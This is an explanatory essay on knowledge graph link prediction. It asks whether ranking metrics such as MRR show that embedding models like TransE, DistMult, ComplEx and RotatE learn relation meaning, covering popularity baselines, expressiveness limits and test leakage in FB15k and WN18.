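# Do Link-Prediction Rankings Show That Knowledge Graph Models Have Learned What Relations Mean?

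## Knowledge graphs, embedding models and ranking scores

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation. Freebase and Wikidata are large, general examples whose entities include people, films and countries. In WordNet, the entities are senses of English words. Knowledge graphs are used for question answering, recommendation and the search for new drugs, but all of them are incomplete. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that over 70% of the people in Freebase had no known place of birth.

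Link prediction is the task of inferring a knowledge graph's missing facts from the facts already in it. A model receives a question such as "Marie Curie, born in, ?" and ranks every entity as a possible answer, and researchers judge the model by how high it ranks the correct one. Papers often also treat good ranks as a sign that the model has captured what relations mean. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) called its embeddings "particularly good at capturing relational semantics". *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) still describes embedding models as "preserving the semantic meaning of triples". Yet Yang and colleagues also conceded that link prediction "only indirectly shows the meaningfulness" of what a model has learned. The strength of this evidence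 depends on what else could produce the same ranks.

### A small example graph

A fact is a triple (h, r, t), made of a head entity h, a relation r and a tail entity t. The thirteen triples below form a graph with eight entities and five relations.

| Relation | Head → tail |
|---|---|
| married to | Marie Curie → Pierre Curie; Pierre Curie → Marie Curie; Irène Joliot-Curie → Frédéric Joliot-Curie |
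| mother of | Marie Curie → Irène Joliot-Curie |
| born in | Marie Curie → Warsaw; Pierre Curie → Paris; Irène Joliot-Curie → Paris; Frédéric Joliot-Curie → Paris |
| city in | Warsaw → Poland; Paris → France |
| nationality | Marie Curie → France; Pierre Curie → France; Irène Joliot-Curie → France |

Three true facts are missing: Frédéric was married to Irène, he was French, and Marie Curie was Polish as well as French. These can serve as test questions.

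### How an embedding model learns

An embedding model gives every entity and relation a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes a score for a triple from its three vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) defines the model as this scoring function, with higher scores for more likely triples. The vectors usually start random, and training adjusts them.

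In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, which treats a relation as a step through space. If (h, r, t) is true, then adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should land near the tail's vector. The score is the negative of the distance by which it misses:

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The distance is either the straight-line one or the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

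A graph contains only true facts, so training has to manufacture false ones. TransE's training procedure takes a true triple and swaps its head or its tail, never both, for a random entity: (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) might become (Marie Curie, born in, France). It then compares the two distances. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

max(0, γ + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted triple),

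where γ is a margin fixed in advance. Suppose γ is 1, the true triple misses by 0.4 and the corrupted one by 0.9. The loss is then 0.5, and the next adjustment pulls the true triple together and pushes the corrupted one apart. Once the corrupted triple misses by at least 1 more than the true one, the pair has nothing left to teach. One side effect is that a random swap sometimes produces a true fact that the graph happens to lack. Replacing Irène by Frédéric in (Irène, nationality, France) does so here, and training then pushes down a triple that the test will want near the top.

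Yang and colleagues proposed the other formula that recurs throughout this literature, DistMult. It multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

With h = (1, 2), r = (3, −1) and t = (2, 1), the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The relation's vector thus weights the product of head and tail in each coordinate. Swapping h and t leaves the sum unchanged, so DistMult treats every relation as if it ran both ways, an assumption that *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) describes as "clearly unrealistic". The original training again used corrupted triples and a margin. *Knowledge Base Completion* reports that later groups kept the formula but got better results by changing the loss or the training settings. A published result therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on its formula.

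### Message passing

A graph neural network computes an entity's vector in rounds from the entities around it. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, multiply each neighbour's vector by a matrix specific to the link's relation and direction, add the results to a transformed copy of the entity's own vector, and apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum. After one round, Frédéric's vector draws on Irène and Paris; after two, it also draws on Marie, Pierre and France. DistMult then scores triples from the finished vectors. NBFNet, the model Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, instead marks the head entity in the question and sends messages outward from it. After several rounds, each candidate tail has a summary of the paths that reach it from the head, and the model uses this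 summary to score the candidate. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) describes such entity representations as dependent on the chosen source node. Because NBFNet works from paths and needs no stored vector for each entity, it can also run on a graph whose entities were not in its training data.

### The ranking protocol

Researchers split a graph's triples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. According to Moon and colleagues, researchers still commonly use the ranking procedure that Bordes and colleagues used in 2013, with the filter they added to it. For the test triple (Marie Curie, nationality, Poland), the procedure works as follows.

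1. Hide the tail, which leaves the question (Marie Curie, nationality, ?).
2. Score every entity in the graph as the missing tail, including the people and the cities.
3. Strike out any other answer that the training, validation or test set lists as correct. France goes, since it would be unfair to penalise a model for preferring one true answer to another.
4. Record the filtered rank of Poland, which is 1 plus the number of remaining entities with a higher score.
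5. Do the same with the head hidden: (?, nationality, Poland).

Rankings need a rule for tied scores. Rossi and colleagues point out that if the expected answer always takes the best place in a tied group, a model that gives every entity the same score gets perfect results. Giving the expected answer the average place in the group avoids this.

Three metrics then each summarize the ranks in one number. Suppose the correct answers to three test questions ranked 1st, 4th and 20th. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/1, 1/4 and 1/20, which is 0.43. Hits@1, the share of questions with the correct answer in first place, is one third. Hits@10, the share with the correct answer in the top ten, is two thirds.

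MRR gives heavy weight to first places. If the answer in 20th place fell to 2,000th, the MRR would slip only from 0.43 to 0.42, while moving the 4th-placed answer to the top would raise it to 0.68. Which model scores better can therefore depend on the metric. Moon and colleagues give the example of one model with ranks 1, 2 and 50 and another with ranks 2, 2 and 5. The first has the higher MRR, 0.51 to 0.40, but the second has the higher Hits@5 because all three of its answers are in the top five. Other objections to the protocol concern the choice of candidates and test questions.

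### Popularity ranking

Suppose a test set contains 100 questions about people's nationality, and the answer to 80 of them is "United States". A predictor ignores the person in the question, always ranks "United States" first, and places every other correct answer at rank 20. Its MRR is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/20) / 100 = 0.81, and its Hits@1 and Hits@10 are both 0.80.

A predictor that does use the person might always narrow the candidates to two countries, one of them correct, and rank the correct one first half the time. Its Hits@10 would be 1.00, but its MRR of 0.75 and Hits@1 of 0.50 would both be lower than those of the predictor that gives everyone the same answer.

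A similar case occurs in FB15k, a benchmark drawn from Freebase. In *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020), Rossi and Matinata found that "United States" has by far the highest degree, meaning it appears in more triples than any other entity. The vast majority of the nationality facts in the test set point to it. They argued that a model that learned to recognise only American citizens could match or beat one that tried to learn nationality in detail.

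Popularity ranking orders answers by how often they occur with the relation, regardless of which entity the question is about. Several groups have compared it with trained models. Jain, Murty and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Matrix-Tensor Factorization for Knowledge Base Inference*, tested only tail prediction. *CoDEx* (2020), which introduced benchmarks drawn from Wikidata, tested head prediction as well. Its version of popularity ranking skips answers that the training data already lists for the same question. FB15k-237 is a pruned version of FB15k, WN18 comes from WordNet, and CoDEx-M is the middle-sized of the Wikidata benchmarks.

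| Benchmark | Questions | Popularity ranking, MRR | Embedding model, MRR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | tails | 0.331 | 0.341 (DistMult) | Jain and colleagues |
| WN18 | tails | 0.031 | 0.759 (DistMult) | Jain and colleagues |
| FB15k-237 | heads and tails | 0.236 | 0.356 (best available) | *CoDEx* |
| CoDEx-M | heads and tails | 0.135 | 0.337 (best available) | *CoDEx* |

On FB15k-237 tails, ranking answers by how common they are scored within 0.01 of a trained DistMult. On WN18 this method was nearly worthless, presumably because few word senses are a common answer to anything. How much popularity can account for therefore varies widely between benchmarks, and a model's score means little without the popularity score on the same questions.

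*CoDEx* traces the effect in FB15k-237 to two kinds of relation. In the first kind, one answer is much more common than the rest. For example, 78.41% of the tails for the gender relation are "male", and eleven relations have only one possible tail. Relations of the second kind have a small fixed set of answers. One such relation links travel destinations to months of the year, and every destination has the same twelve. After the months already seen in training are removed, very few candidates remain, so a model can guess correctly without knowing anything about the climate. On nearly 40% of the test set, the embedding model improved on the popularity baseline by less than five percentage points, and on 15% it performed the same or worse.

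The comparison shows that correct answers to those questions do not distinguish the embedding model from a predictor that counts. It does not prove that the embedding model was itself counting, because two predictors can be right about the same question for different reasons.

### Local structure and relation semantics

Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, separate three things a model might draw on:

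- answer frequencies, such as how often each entity is the tail of "nationality"
- bare connectivity, meaning which entities have links between them, regardless of the relation
- patterns among relations, which they call motifs: small labelled pieces of graph that recur, such as a triangle of person, birthplace and country

Any of the three can answer the question (Frédéric, nationality, ?). France is the only nationality in the training facts, so frequency puts it first. Connectivity also favors France, because two two-step routes lead there from Frédéric, one through Paris and one through Irène, and no other entity has more than one such route. The pattern "born in X, X is a city in Y, so nationality Y" also gives France, through Paris. A rank of 1 on this question would not show which of the three a model had used.

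For (Marie Curie, nationality, ?), with Poland as the expected answer, only the birthplace pattern singles out Poland. Once France is filtered out, none of the seven remaining entities has appeared as a nationality, so popularity ranking ties them all and Poland gets the average rank of 4. Distance ranks Poland no higher than Paris or Frédéric, and below Pierre, Irène and Warsaw, which all link directly to Marie.

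"Local structure" here means information that a predictor can get from the part of the graph near the question or from simple counts: answer frequencies, distances between entities, and one-step patterns. Bordes and colleagues used similar language when they described modelling such data as "extracting local or global connectivity patterns between entities", a more modest description than later ones that refer to semantics.

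"Relation semantics" is harder to define, because people use the term in at least three senses. One is logical behaviour. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines the patterns that most later work refers to. A relation is symmetric if r(x, y) implies r(y, x). Two relations are inverse if one holds from y to x whenever the other holds from x to y, as with hypernym and hyponym. A relation is composed of two others if it holds from x to z whenever the first holds from x to y and the second from y to z. Researchers can test logical behaviour on a graph more directly than the other senses, because the premises and the conclusion are all triples.

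Learning what a relation means could also mean learning which types of entity it joins, as "nationality" joins people to countries. A model that has learned this can rule out nearly every candidate, but so can a count of past tails, because anything that has already been the tail of "nationality" is probably a country. Douglas and colleagues showed how much types alone can achieve on ogbl-wikikg2, a Wikidata benchmark of 2.5 million entities whose test ranks the right answer against a random sample of 500 others. One relation links people to the languages they speak or write. Only about 250 entities are languages, so the sample contains at least one of them only about 5% of the time, and any predictor that prefers languages will usually rank the right one first. Popularity ranking reached a tail MRR of 0.23 on this benchmark, and this relation alone contributed about 0.10 of that.

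The remaining reading is a relation's intended meaning outside the graph, such as the connection between a person and their birthplace for "born in". TransE and DistMult have no access to this meaning except through the links. Renaming "born in" to "relation 17" throughout the data would change nothing that these models use in training, so the ranks would be the same. High ranks from such models can at most be evidence of logical behaviour or of types.

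Local structure and relation semantics also overlap. Sun and colleagues use marriage as their standard example of a symmetric relation. To answer (Frédéric, married to, ?), a predictor need only find the triple (Irène, married to, Frédéric) and reverse it. This one-step lookup is as local as a pattern can be, and the symmetry it relies on is part of what marriage means. A model that answers correctly has used local structure and respected the relation's semantics, so asking which of the two it "really" did is not useful.

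Two narrower questions are more useful. The first is whether the predictor needed the relation's name. A relation-blind predictor, which has the links but not their labels, finds Irène and Paris both one step from Frédéric and cannot tell which is his wife and which is his birthplace. The second is whether the predictor applies a pattern only to the relations that have it. DistMult scores every triple the same in both directions. This is correct for marriage, but it also gives (Irène, mother of, Marie) exactly the same score as (Marie, mother of, Irène). None of the three test facts in the example graph would reveal this mistake, because the protocol builds its questions only from true triples. The high score for Marie could lower the correct answer's rank only if the test set included the fact that Irène was the mother of Hélène and the model had to predict Irène's child.

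## What embedding models can express about relations

DistMult's formula gives a triple and its reverse the same score, and training cannot change this. The main theoretical argument that other models learn what relations mean also starts from their formulas. In these models, a logical pattern among relations corresponds to a simple equation between relation vectors. If training produces vectors that satisfy the equation, the model can apply the pattern to facts that were not in its training data.

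### Relation patterns as equations

In TransE, a triple fits perfectly when h + r = t. Suppose that two known facts link a person to a city and the city to a country:

person + born in = city

city + city in = country

Substituting one equation into the other gives person + (born in + city in) = country. If the vector for "nationality" equals born in + city in, TransE gives a perfect score to the person's nationality even when that fact is missing from the graph. For inverse relations, reversing a step means subtracting its vector, so "child of" should have the vector of "parent of" with its sign reversed.

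Adding relation vectors gives the same result in any order, even though order matters in family relations. Sun and colleagues illustrate composition with the fact that one's mother's husband is one's father. In the reverse order, one's husband's mother is one's mother-in-law. Both compositions add the vectors for "mother" and "husband", so exact composition would give "father" and "mother-in-law" the same vector.

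Symmetric relations cause a worse problem. If Marie + married to = Pierre and Pierre + married to = Marie, then adding the two equations leaves 2 × married to = 0. The relation's vector has to be zero, and Marie and Pierre have to share the same vector. In practice, triples need not fit perfectly. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, show that for the two directions just to score the same, a non-zero relation vector must be at right angles to the difference between the two people's vectors. By Pythagoras, both triples then miss by at least the length of the relation's vector, so shrinking it towards zero still improves the fit.

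TransE has a similar problem with questions that have several answers. Marie + nationality should equal both France and Poland, so training moves the vectors for the two countries closer together. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) also describes this general weakness of TransE.

DistMult always gives (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) the same score, because it multiplies the embeddings together and the order of multiplication does not matter. A model that scores (Marie, parent of, Irène) highly must therefore score (Irène, parent of, Marie) just as highly, so it cannot distinguish "parent of" from its inverse, "child of". This flaw often does not show up in rankings, because the reversed triple usually has the wrong types of entity.

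Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, repaired this with ComplEx, which keeps DistMult's product but uses complex numbers. A complex number a + bi has a real part a and an imaginary part b, where i² = −1, and its conjugate is a − bi. ComplEx multiplies head, relation and the conjugate of the tail, then keeps the real part of the sum. *Data-dependent Learning of Symmetric/Antisymmetric Relations for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) splits the score into real and imaginary parts. Grouped by the relation's two parts, the score for one coordinate is

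Re(r) × [Re(h)Re(t) + Im(h)Im(t)] + Im(r) × [Re(h)Im(t) − Im(h)Re(t)]

Swapping h and t leaves the first bracket unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. If h = 1 + 2i and t = 3 + i, the brackets equal 5 and −5. With r = 1, the triple and its reverse both score 5, which suits a symmetric relation such as marriage. With r = −i, the triple scores 5 and its reverse −5, which suits a one-way relation such as motherhood. The vector for a symmetric relation therefore needs imaginary parts near zero. According to *Complex and Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2017), ComplEx can learn this easily because it works with complex numbers directly. For an inverse relation, ComplEx can use the conjugate of the original relation's vector.

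Sun and colleagues' model, RotatE, also uses complex numbers but treats a relation as a set of rotations. Each coordinate of an entity is a point in a plane, the relation turns it by some angle, and the score falls as the distance between the turned head and the tail grows. Two half-turns bring a point back to where it started, so half-turns can represent marriage without putting Marie and Pierre in the same place. Inverse relations have opposite angles, and the angles of a composed relation are the sums of the angles of its parts. Like TransE, RotatE has difficulty distinguishing a spouse's mother from a mother's spouse, because angles add up to the same total in any order.

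The table gives the condition for each pattern, with "no" where Sun and colleagues judge that the model cannot represent it.

| Pattern | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | only if r = 0 | always | imaginary parts are 0 | every angle is 0° or 180° |
| Antisymmetry (true one way, false the other) | r is not 0 | no | real parts are 0 | some other angle |
| Inversion | r₂ = −r₁ | no | r₂ is the conjugate of r₁ | opposite angles |
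| Composition | r₁ = r₂ + r₃ | no | no | angles add |

### Full expressiveness

A model is fully expressive if it can reproduce any graph. In Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert's definition, for any set of true triples and any non-overlapping set of false ones, a model with enough dimensions must have vectors and a threshold for each relation that separate the true triples from the false ones.

TransE fails this test. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, while the three reversed triples are false. With straight-line distance, the squared miss of (x, beats, y) is

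‖x − y‖² + 2r·(x − y) + ‖r‖²

The middle terms add up to zero over the three true triples and also over the three false ones. The other terms are the same in both directions, so the two totals are equal. The true triples therefore cannot all have smaller errors than the false ones, whatever the number of dimensions.

ComplEx is fully expressive, meaning it can fit any graph, and so is SimplE, a relative of DistMult that gives each entity separate vectors for its appearances as head and as tail. But a model that can fit any graph can also store one without finding any rule in it. For example, RESCAL, an older model, represents a relation as a square table of numbers, a matrix M, and scores a triple as hᵀMt. If each of the eight entities in the Curie family graph has its own coordinate, so that Marie is (1, 0, 0, …) and Pierre is (0, 1, 0, …), the score of a triple is one cell of the relation's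 matrix. With 1 in the cells of the thirteen known facts and 0 in all the others, the model reproduces the graph perfectly. But it gives Frédéric's marriage to Irène, which is true but missing from the graph, a score of 0, the same as a marriage between Paris and Poland.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert describe the number of dimensions as a control on how cautious a model is. With few dimensions, entities have to share coordinates, and the model predicts new facts, some of them unwarranted. With too many, it may only reproduce the graph it was trained on. A fully expressive model's predictions about missing facts therefore depend on its size and training, because its formula can represent any set of facts.

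### Rules that hold throughout the vector space

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also set a stricter test, in which a model must satisfy a rule for every possible vector, so that the rule would still hold for entities added later. For the rule "if X is the mother of Y, then X is a parent of Y", any pair of vectors that passes the threshold for "mother of" must also pass the one for "parent of".

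There is a proof that in bilinear models, the family that includes RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx, one relation can imply another only if one relation's matrix is a multiple of the other's. Suppose such a model must satisfy two rules, that mothers are parents and that fathers are parents. The matrices for "mother of", "father of" and "parent of" must then all be multiples of one another, so for any pair of people the model compares the same number with a different cut-off for each relation. Whichever of "mother of" and "father of" has the stricter cut-off implies the other, so either every mother is a father or every father is a mother. The only exception is when a relation holds for all pairs or for none. SimplE also has trouble with rules that combine two relations, such as "a person born in a city was born in the country that contains it". It can satisfy such a rule only if the two premises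 never hold together or the conclusion always holds.

This limitation does not prevent a fully expressive model from fitting any finite graph in which all mothers are parents and no mother is a father. But the model cannot guarantee the rule for a vector that does not represent an entity in the graph, so its agreement with the rule is a fact about the stored entities.

As an alternative, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert suggest representing each relation by a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Such regions can respect the large class of rules in which each premise shares at most one variable with the premises before it, including the birthplace rule. But their construction uses one dimension for every entity, and they prove that some rule sets need almost that many dimensions.

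### How many dimensions a ranking needs

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* gives a lower limit on the number of dimensions needed by a much wider range of models. It covers any model that turns the question into one vector and each candidate into another, then scores the candidate by their dot product, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products. Such a model needs at least n − 1 dimensions to be able to produce every possible ranking of n entities. The limit applies to DistMult, ComplEx and the many neural networks that use a dot product in their last step, but not to TransE, RotatE or NBFNet.

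An example with three entities in one dimension shows why. Let their vectors be the single numbers A = −1, B = 1 and C = 2. The ranking is C, B, A if the question's number is positive and A, B, C if it is negative. No question can rank B first or last, however powerful the network that computes the question's number, so four of the six possible rankings are impossible. In two dimensions the entities can form a triangle, which makes all six rankings possible.

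FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, so the theorem requires 14,540 dimensions, while models usually have between a hundred and ten thousand. But no real graph requires every ranking. The correct answers only have to score above the wrong ones, and the same paper constructs a solution that does this with far fewer dimensions. The entities are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and entity t has the vector (1, t, t², …). The question's vector holds the coefficients of a polynomial, so its dot product with entity t's vector is the polynomial's value at t. The polynomial only has to be positive at the correct answers and negative at all the other entities. For a single correct answer at position a, the parabola ¼ − (t − a)² works. It has three coefficients, so three dimensions would suffice for a graph of any size if every question had one answer.

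The construction needs more dimensions for questions with many answers. The question with the most answers in FB15k-237 has 4,364, which takes 8,729 dimensions, or 1,185 after reordering the entities to put those with shared questions side by side. Fewer dimensions may also be enough. In practice, DistMult and ComplEx may be unable to form the right polynomial because they have to build the question's vector from the head's and the relation's. With any model, training may also fail to reach such a finely balanced solution.

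The construction is another lookup table. The entities can be numbered arbitrarily and each question has its own polynomial, so nothing in the construction connects "born in" with "nationality". A model can rank the known facts perfectly without satisfying any of the equations in the table of patterns.

The limit also seems to matter little on FB15k-237, the usual benchmark. The paper replaced the dot-product output with a mixture of several probability distributions, which avoids the limit. At 1,000 dimensions, this raised the models' average MRR by only 0.002 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.035 on Hetionet, a larger and denser biomedical graph.

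### Predictions from word embeddings

Most of these results show what a formula permits. In *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings*, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019) tried to work out what each relation requires of a model, then checked whether models that meet the requirement perform better.

"Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings" starts from word embeddings, which are vectors that reflect which words occur near each other in text. The words that occur near "king" differ from those near "man" in roughly the way that the words near "queen" differ from those near "woman". Theory predicts that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" then gives the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". To represent this kind of relation, a model needs to add a vector, as TransE does. Other pairs, such as "milk"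 and "cheese", are related because both occur near some of the same words, including "dairy" and "breakfast". Their vectors should agree in some directions but can differ in others. To test for this kind of relation, a model has to suppress the irrelevant directions, which requires multiplication.

From this, Allen and colleagues derived three kinds of relation. Relatedness needs only multiplication. Specialisation (a reform and a land reform) and a broader kind they call context shift (a whole and its part) also need addition. They predicted that DistMult would do well on relatedness and that MuRE, which both multiplies and adds, would do best overall. The table shows some of their Hits@10 results on WN18RR, a version of WN18 without its inverse relations.

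| Relation | Kind | TransE | DistMult | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb group | relatedness | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| derivationally related form | relatedness | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| hypernym | specialisation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| has part | context shift | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| topic of domain | context shift | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| all relations | | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The order is as predicted, but there are other possible reasons for it. The relatedness relations in WordNet largely run both ways, so a model can answer many of these questions by reversing a known triple. The contrast between adding and multiplying is also weaker than the TransE column suggests. Allen and colleagues tested a version of MuRE that only adds, and it reached 0.52, slightly above DistMult. Unlike TransE, this version has a bias for each entity, a number that raises or lowers the entity's score in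 every question. A model could easily use this bias to store the entity's popularity. On NELL-995, a graph of facts extracted from text, MuRE's overall score was 0.52 and DistMult's was 0.51.

The learned vectors give some independent support. A relatedness relation should require adding little or nothing to an entity's embedding, and in MuRE the vectors added for these relations were all shorter than those for the other kinds of relation. In TransE, the vector lengths of the two groups overlapped.

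Allen and colleagues also used the models to classify individual triples as true or false. All the models were nearly perfect on the training triples, but on test triples for "hypernym", DistMult correctly classified 2% of the true ones and MuRE 22%. Both had fitted the known hypernyms without learning a pattern that covered most of the missing ones.

### What training finds

Trouillon and Gaussier's group had already looked for this gap using noise-free synthetic data. They generated random relations among 50 entities and made them symmetric, antisymmetric, transitive or a combination of these. When trained on one relation at a time with 80% of the data, TransE handled symmetry by setting the relation's vector to zero, but it did badly on antisymmetry, even though it has a tick for that pattern in the table. This may be because random antisymmetric relations contain many cycles like the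 one in rock–paper–scissors. A tick for antisymmetry means that a model can represent some antisymmetric relations, not all of them.

Trouillon and colleagues then trained each model on five relations together and compared it with a program that applied the correct logical rules to the same facts. ComplEx matched the program when trained on 80% of the data. With 10%, even the best models were 10 points of average precision behind. ComplEx used the same formula in both cases, so the shortfall came from learning. They warn against treating 80% as a general requirement, because relations in real graphs are correlated and learning one can help a model learn another.

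Training sometimes produces the algebraic solution. Sun and colleagues found that in a RotatE model trained on WN18, the angles for "similar to", a symmetric relation, were all close to zero or a half-turn, while those for "hypernym" were not. The angles for "hypernym" and its inverse, "hyponym", added up to zero or a full turn. The researchers also found a composed relation in FB15k-237 whose angles were the sums of the angles for two other relations.

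Good rankings are much weaker evidence of such solutions. Sun and colleagues first compared RotatE's MRR of 0.338 on FB15k-237 with a published 0.247 for ComplEx, and attributed the difference to ComplEx's inability to represent composition. When they retrained ComplEx with RotatE's loss and its method of choosing false triples, its MRR rose to 0.319. This closed nearly four fifths of the gap without changing what ComplEx can represent. On FB15k, the same changes raised TransE's MRR from 0.463 to 0.735, although TransE still had no good way to represent symmetry.

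Even a test designed around composition can fail to show whether a model combines relations. In one task from the Countries benchmark, the model must predict which region a country is in, and the intended rule is that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour. In TransE, this rule becomes "neighbour of" + "located in" = "located in", so the vector for "neighbour of" must be zero and neighbouring countries must share a point. A model can thus solve the task by giving neighbours similar vectors, which depends more on closeness in the graph than on combining two relations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, TransE and RotatE scored 1.00 on this task, and ComplEx, which has no equation for composition, scored 0.98.

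## Leaked and redundant facts in the benchmarks

Most published link-prediction scores come from four datasets. Bordes and colleagues created FB15k and WN18 for their 2013 paper on TransE. Both turned out to contain many test questions whose answers also appeared in the training data in another form, so other researchers cut the datasets down to make FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

| Dataset | Relations | Entities | Test triples | Validation triples | Training triples |
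|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 1,345 | 14,951 | 59,071 | 50,000 | 483,142 |
| FB15k-237 | 237 | 14,541 | 20,466 | 17,535 | 272,115 |
| WN18 | 18 | 40,943 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 141,442 |
| WN18RR | 11 | 40,943 | 3,134 | 3,034 | 86,835 |

*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bordes and colleagues built FB15k. They kept the Freebase entities that Wikipedia also covered and that appeared at least 100 times in Freebase, and the relations with at least 100 facts. They then split the 592,213 triples at random into training, validation and test sets. According to Rossi and Matinata, they built WN18 by removing rare entities and relations from WordNet in several rounds.

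### Facts stored in both directions

Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction. For example, it contained both (A Room with a View, directed by, James Ivory) and (James Ivory, director of, A Room with a View). A random split often puts one triple from such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A predictor can then answer the test question by finding the training triple and reversing it. This is called test leakage, because the test fact can be read almost directly from the training data.

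Akrami and colleagues found that 41,529 of FB15k's 59,071 test triples, or 70%, have a reverse triple in the training set. In WN18 the figure is 4,658 out of 5,000, or 93%, because WordNet also records inverse relations such as "has part" and "part of" separately. They argue that nobody would need to make these predictions. Freebase added both triples at the same time, so a user who lacked one would also lack the other.

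### Predictors that only look for direct links

Toutanova and Chen were the first to report the problem, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015). They built a model with no entity vectors. To score a candidate triple (h, r, t), it checks which other relations link h and t in the training data, in either direction. The model learns a weight for each pairing of such a relation with r, and the score is the sum of the weights for the relations it finds. For "directed by", training gives a large weight to a "director of" link running the other way. The model cannot use paths longer than one step.

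A second version of the model also has a weight for each entity as the head or tail of each relation, which amounts to ranking entities by popularity. The table compares the MRR of both versions with DistMult's. On the two Freebase datasets, all the models ranked only entities of a plausible type. The DistMult score for WN18 is the one Yang and colleagues published.

| Predictor | FB15k | WN18 | FB15k-237 |
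|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| Popularity | 0.217 | 0.029 | 0.235 |
| Direct links and popularity | 0.821 | 0.940 | 0.226 |
| DistMult | 0.631 | 0.830 | 0.253 |

The direct-link model did well on the original datasets because a training fact already links the two entities in 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's. Toutanova and Chen were more surprised that embedding models with hundreds of dimensions had not learned to use these links equally well. Five years later, the embedding models that Akrami and colleagues tested still scored only 0.79 on FB15k.

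To create a harder test, Toutanova and Chen took the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and identified those that shared at least 97% of their entity pairs with another relation, in the same or the opposite direction. They kept one relation from each group of matches, which left 237. They also removed every validation and test triple whose two entities had any direct link in the training set. On the resulting dataset, FB15k-237, the direct-link model has no links to use, so its ranking is essentially random. DistMult does better than that, but only slightly better than ranking by popularity.

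Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017), used an even simpler predictor that detects inverse relations and reverses known triples. It matched the best published results on WN18 and FB15k. Akrami and colleagues report that it ranked the correct answer first 68.9% of the time on FB15k (Hits@1). The version of the rule used by Akrami's group treats two relations as matching if they share more than 80% of their entity pairs.

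| Hits@1 | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 71.6% | 1.1% | 96.4% | 34.8% |
| Best embedding model tested | 73.8% | 26.2% | 94.6% | 42.8% |

Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR to remove this shortcut. Fourteen of WN18's 18 relations form seven inverse pairs, and dropping one relation from each pair leaves 11.

### Duplicate and Cartesian product relations

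Akrami and colleagues looked for other kinds of redundancy as well. They used the following definitions:

- **Reverse relations** hold between the same entities in opposite directions, like "directed by" and "director of". For FB15k, Akrami and colleagues took these pairs from Freebase's own records. A symmetric relation is its own reverse.
- **Duplicate relations** have nearly the same entity pairs. If T₁ and T₂ are the sets of (head, tail) pairs for two relations, the shared pairs must make up more than 80% of T₁ and also more than 80% of T₂. **Reverse duplicates** meet the same condition after the heads and tails of one relation change places.
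- **Cartesian product relations** link nearly every one of their heads to nearly every one of their tails. The number of triples must exceed 80% of the number of heads multiplied by the number of tails. A relation with 10 cities as heads and 12 months as tails could have 120 triples, so it would qualify with 97.

In FB15k, one relation gives the position a footballer has played over his career, and another gives the position he plays for a particular team. Since most players never change position, the player-position pairs found in both relations make up 87% of the first and 97% of the second.

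Many of these relations are by-products of the way FB15k simplifies Freebase. Freebase often records a fact with more than two parts by linking them all to an extra node. For example, one such node connects Tokyo, January and an average low temperature of 34 degrees Fahrenheit. FB15k has no extra nodes, so it joins two of the links into one and records only that Tokyo has a climate in January. This is true of every city, and it leaves out the temperature, which would have been worth predicting. Joined links of this kind make up 396,148 of FB15k's 592,213 triples, and they are involved in 80 of its 84 pairs of duplicate relations.

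Reverse triples are by far the most common form of redundancy. Only 2,701 FB15k test triples have a duplicate in the training set, and 1,847 have a reverse duplicate. The 142 Cartesian product relations account for 13,038 triples in the whole dataset, or about 2%. But models score well on all these relations. ConvE, the neural network that Dettmers and colleagues introduced, had an MRR of 0.72 on reverse relations, 0.95 on duplicates of either kind and 0.88 on Cartesian products, but 0.44 on the rest.

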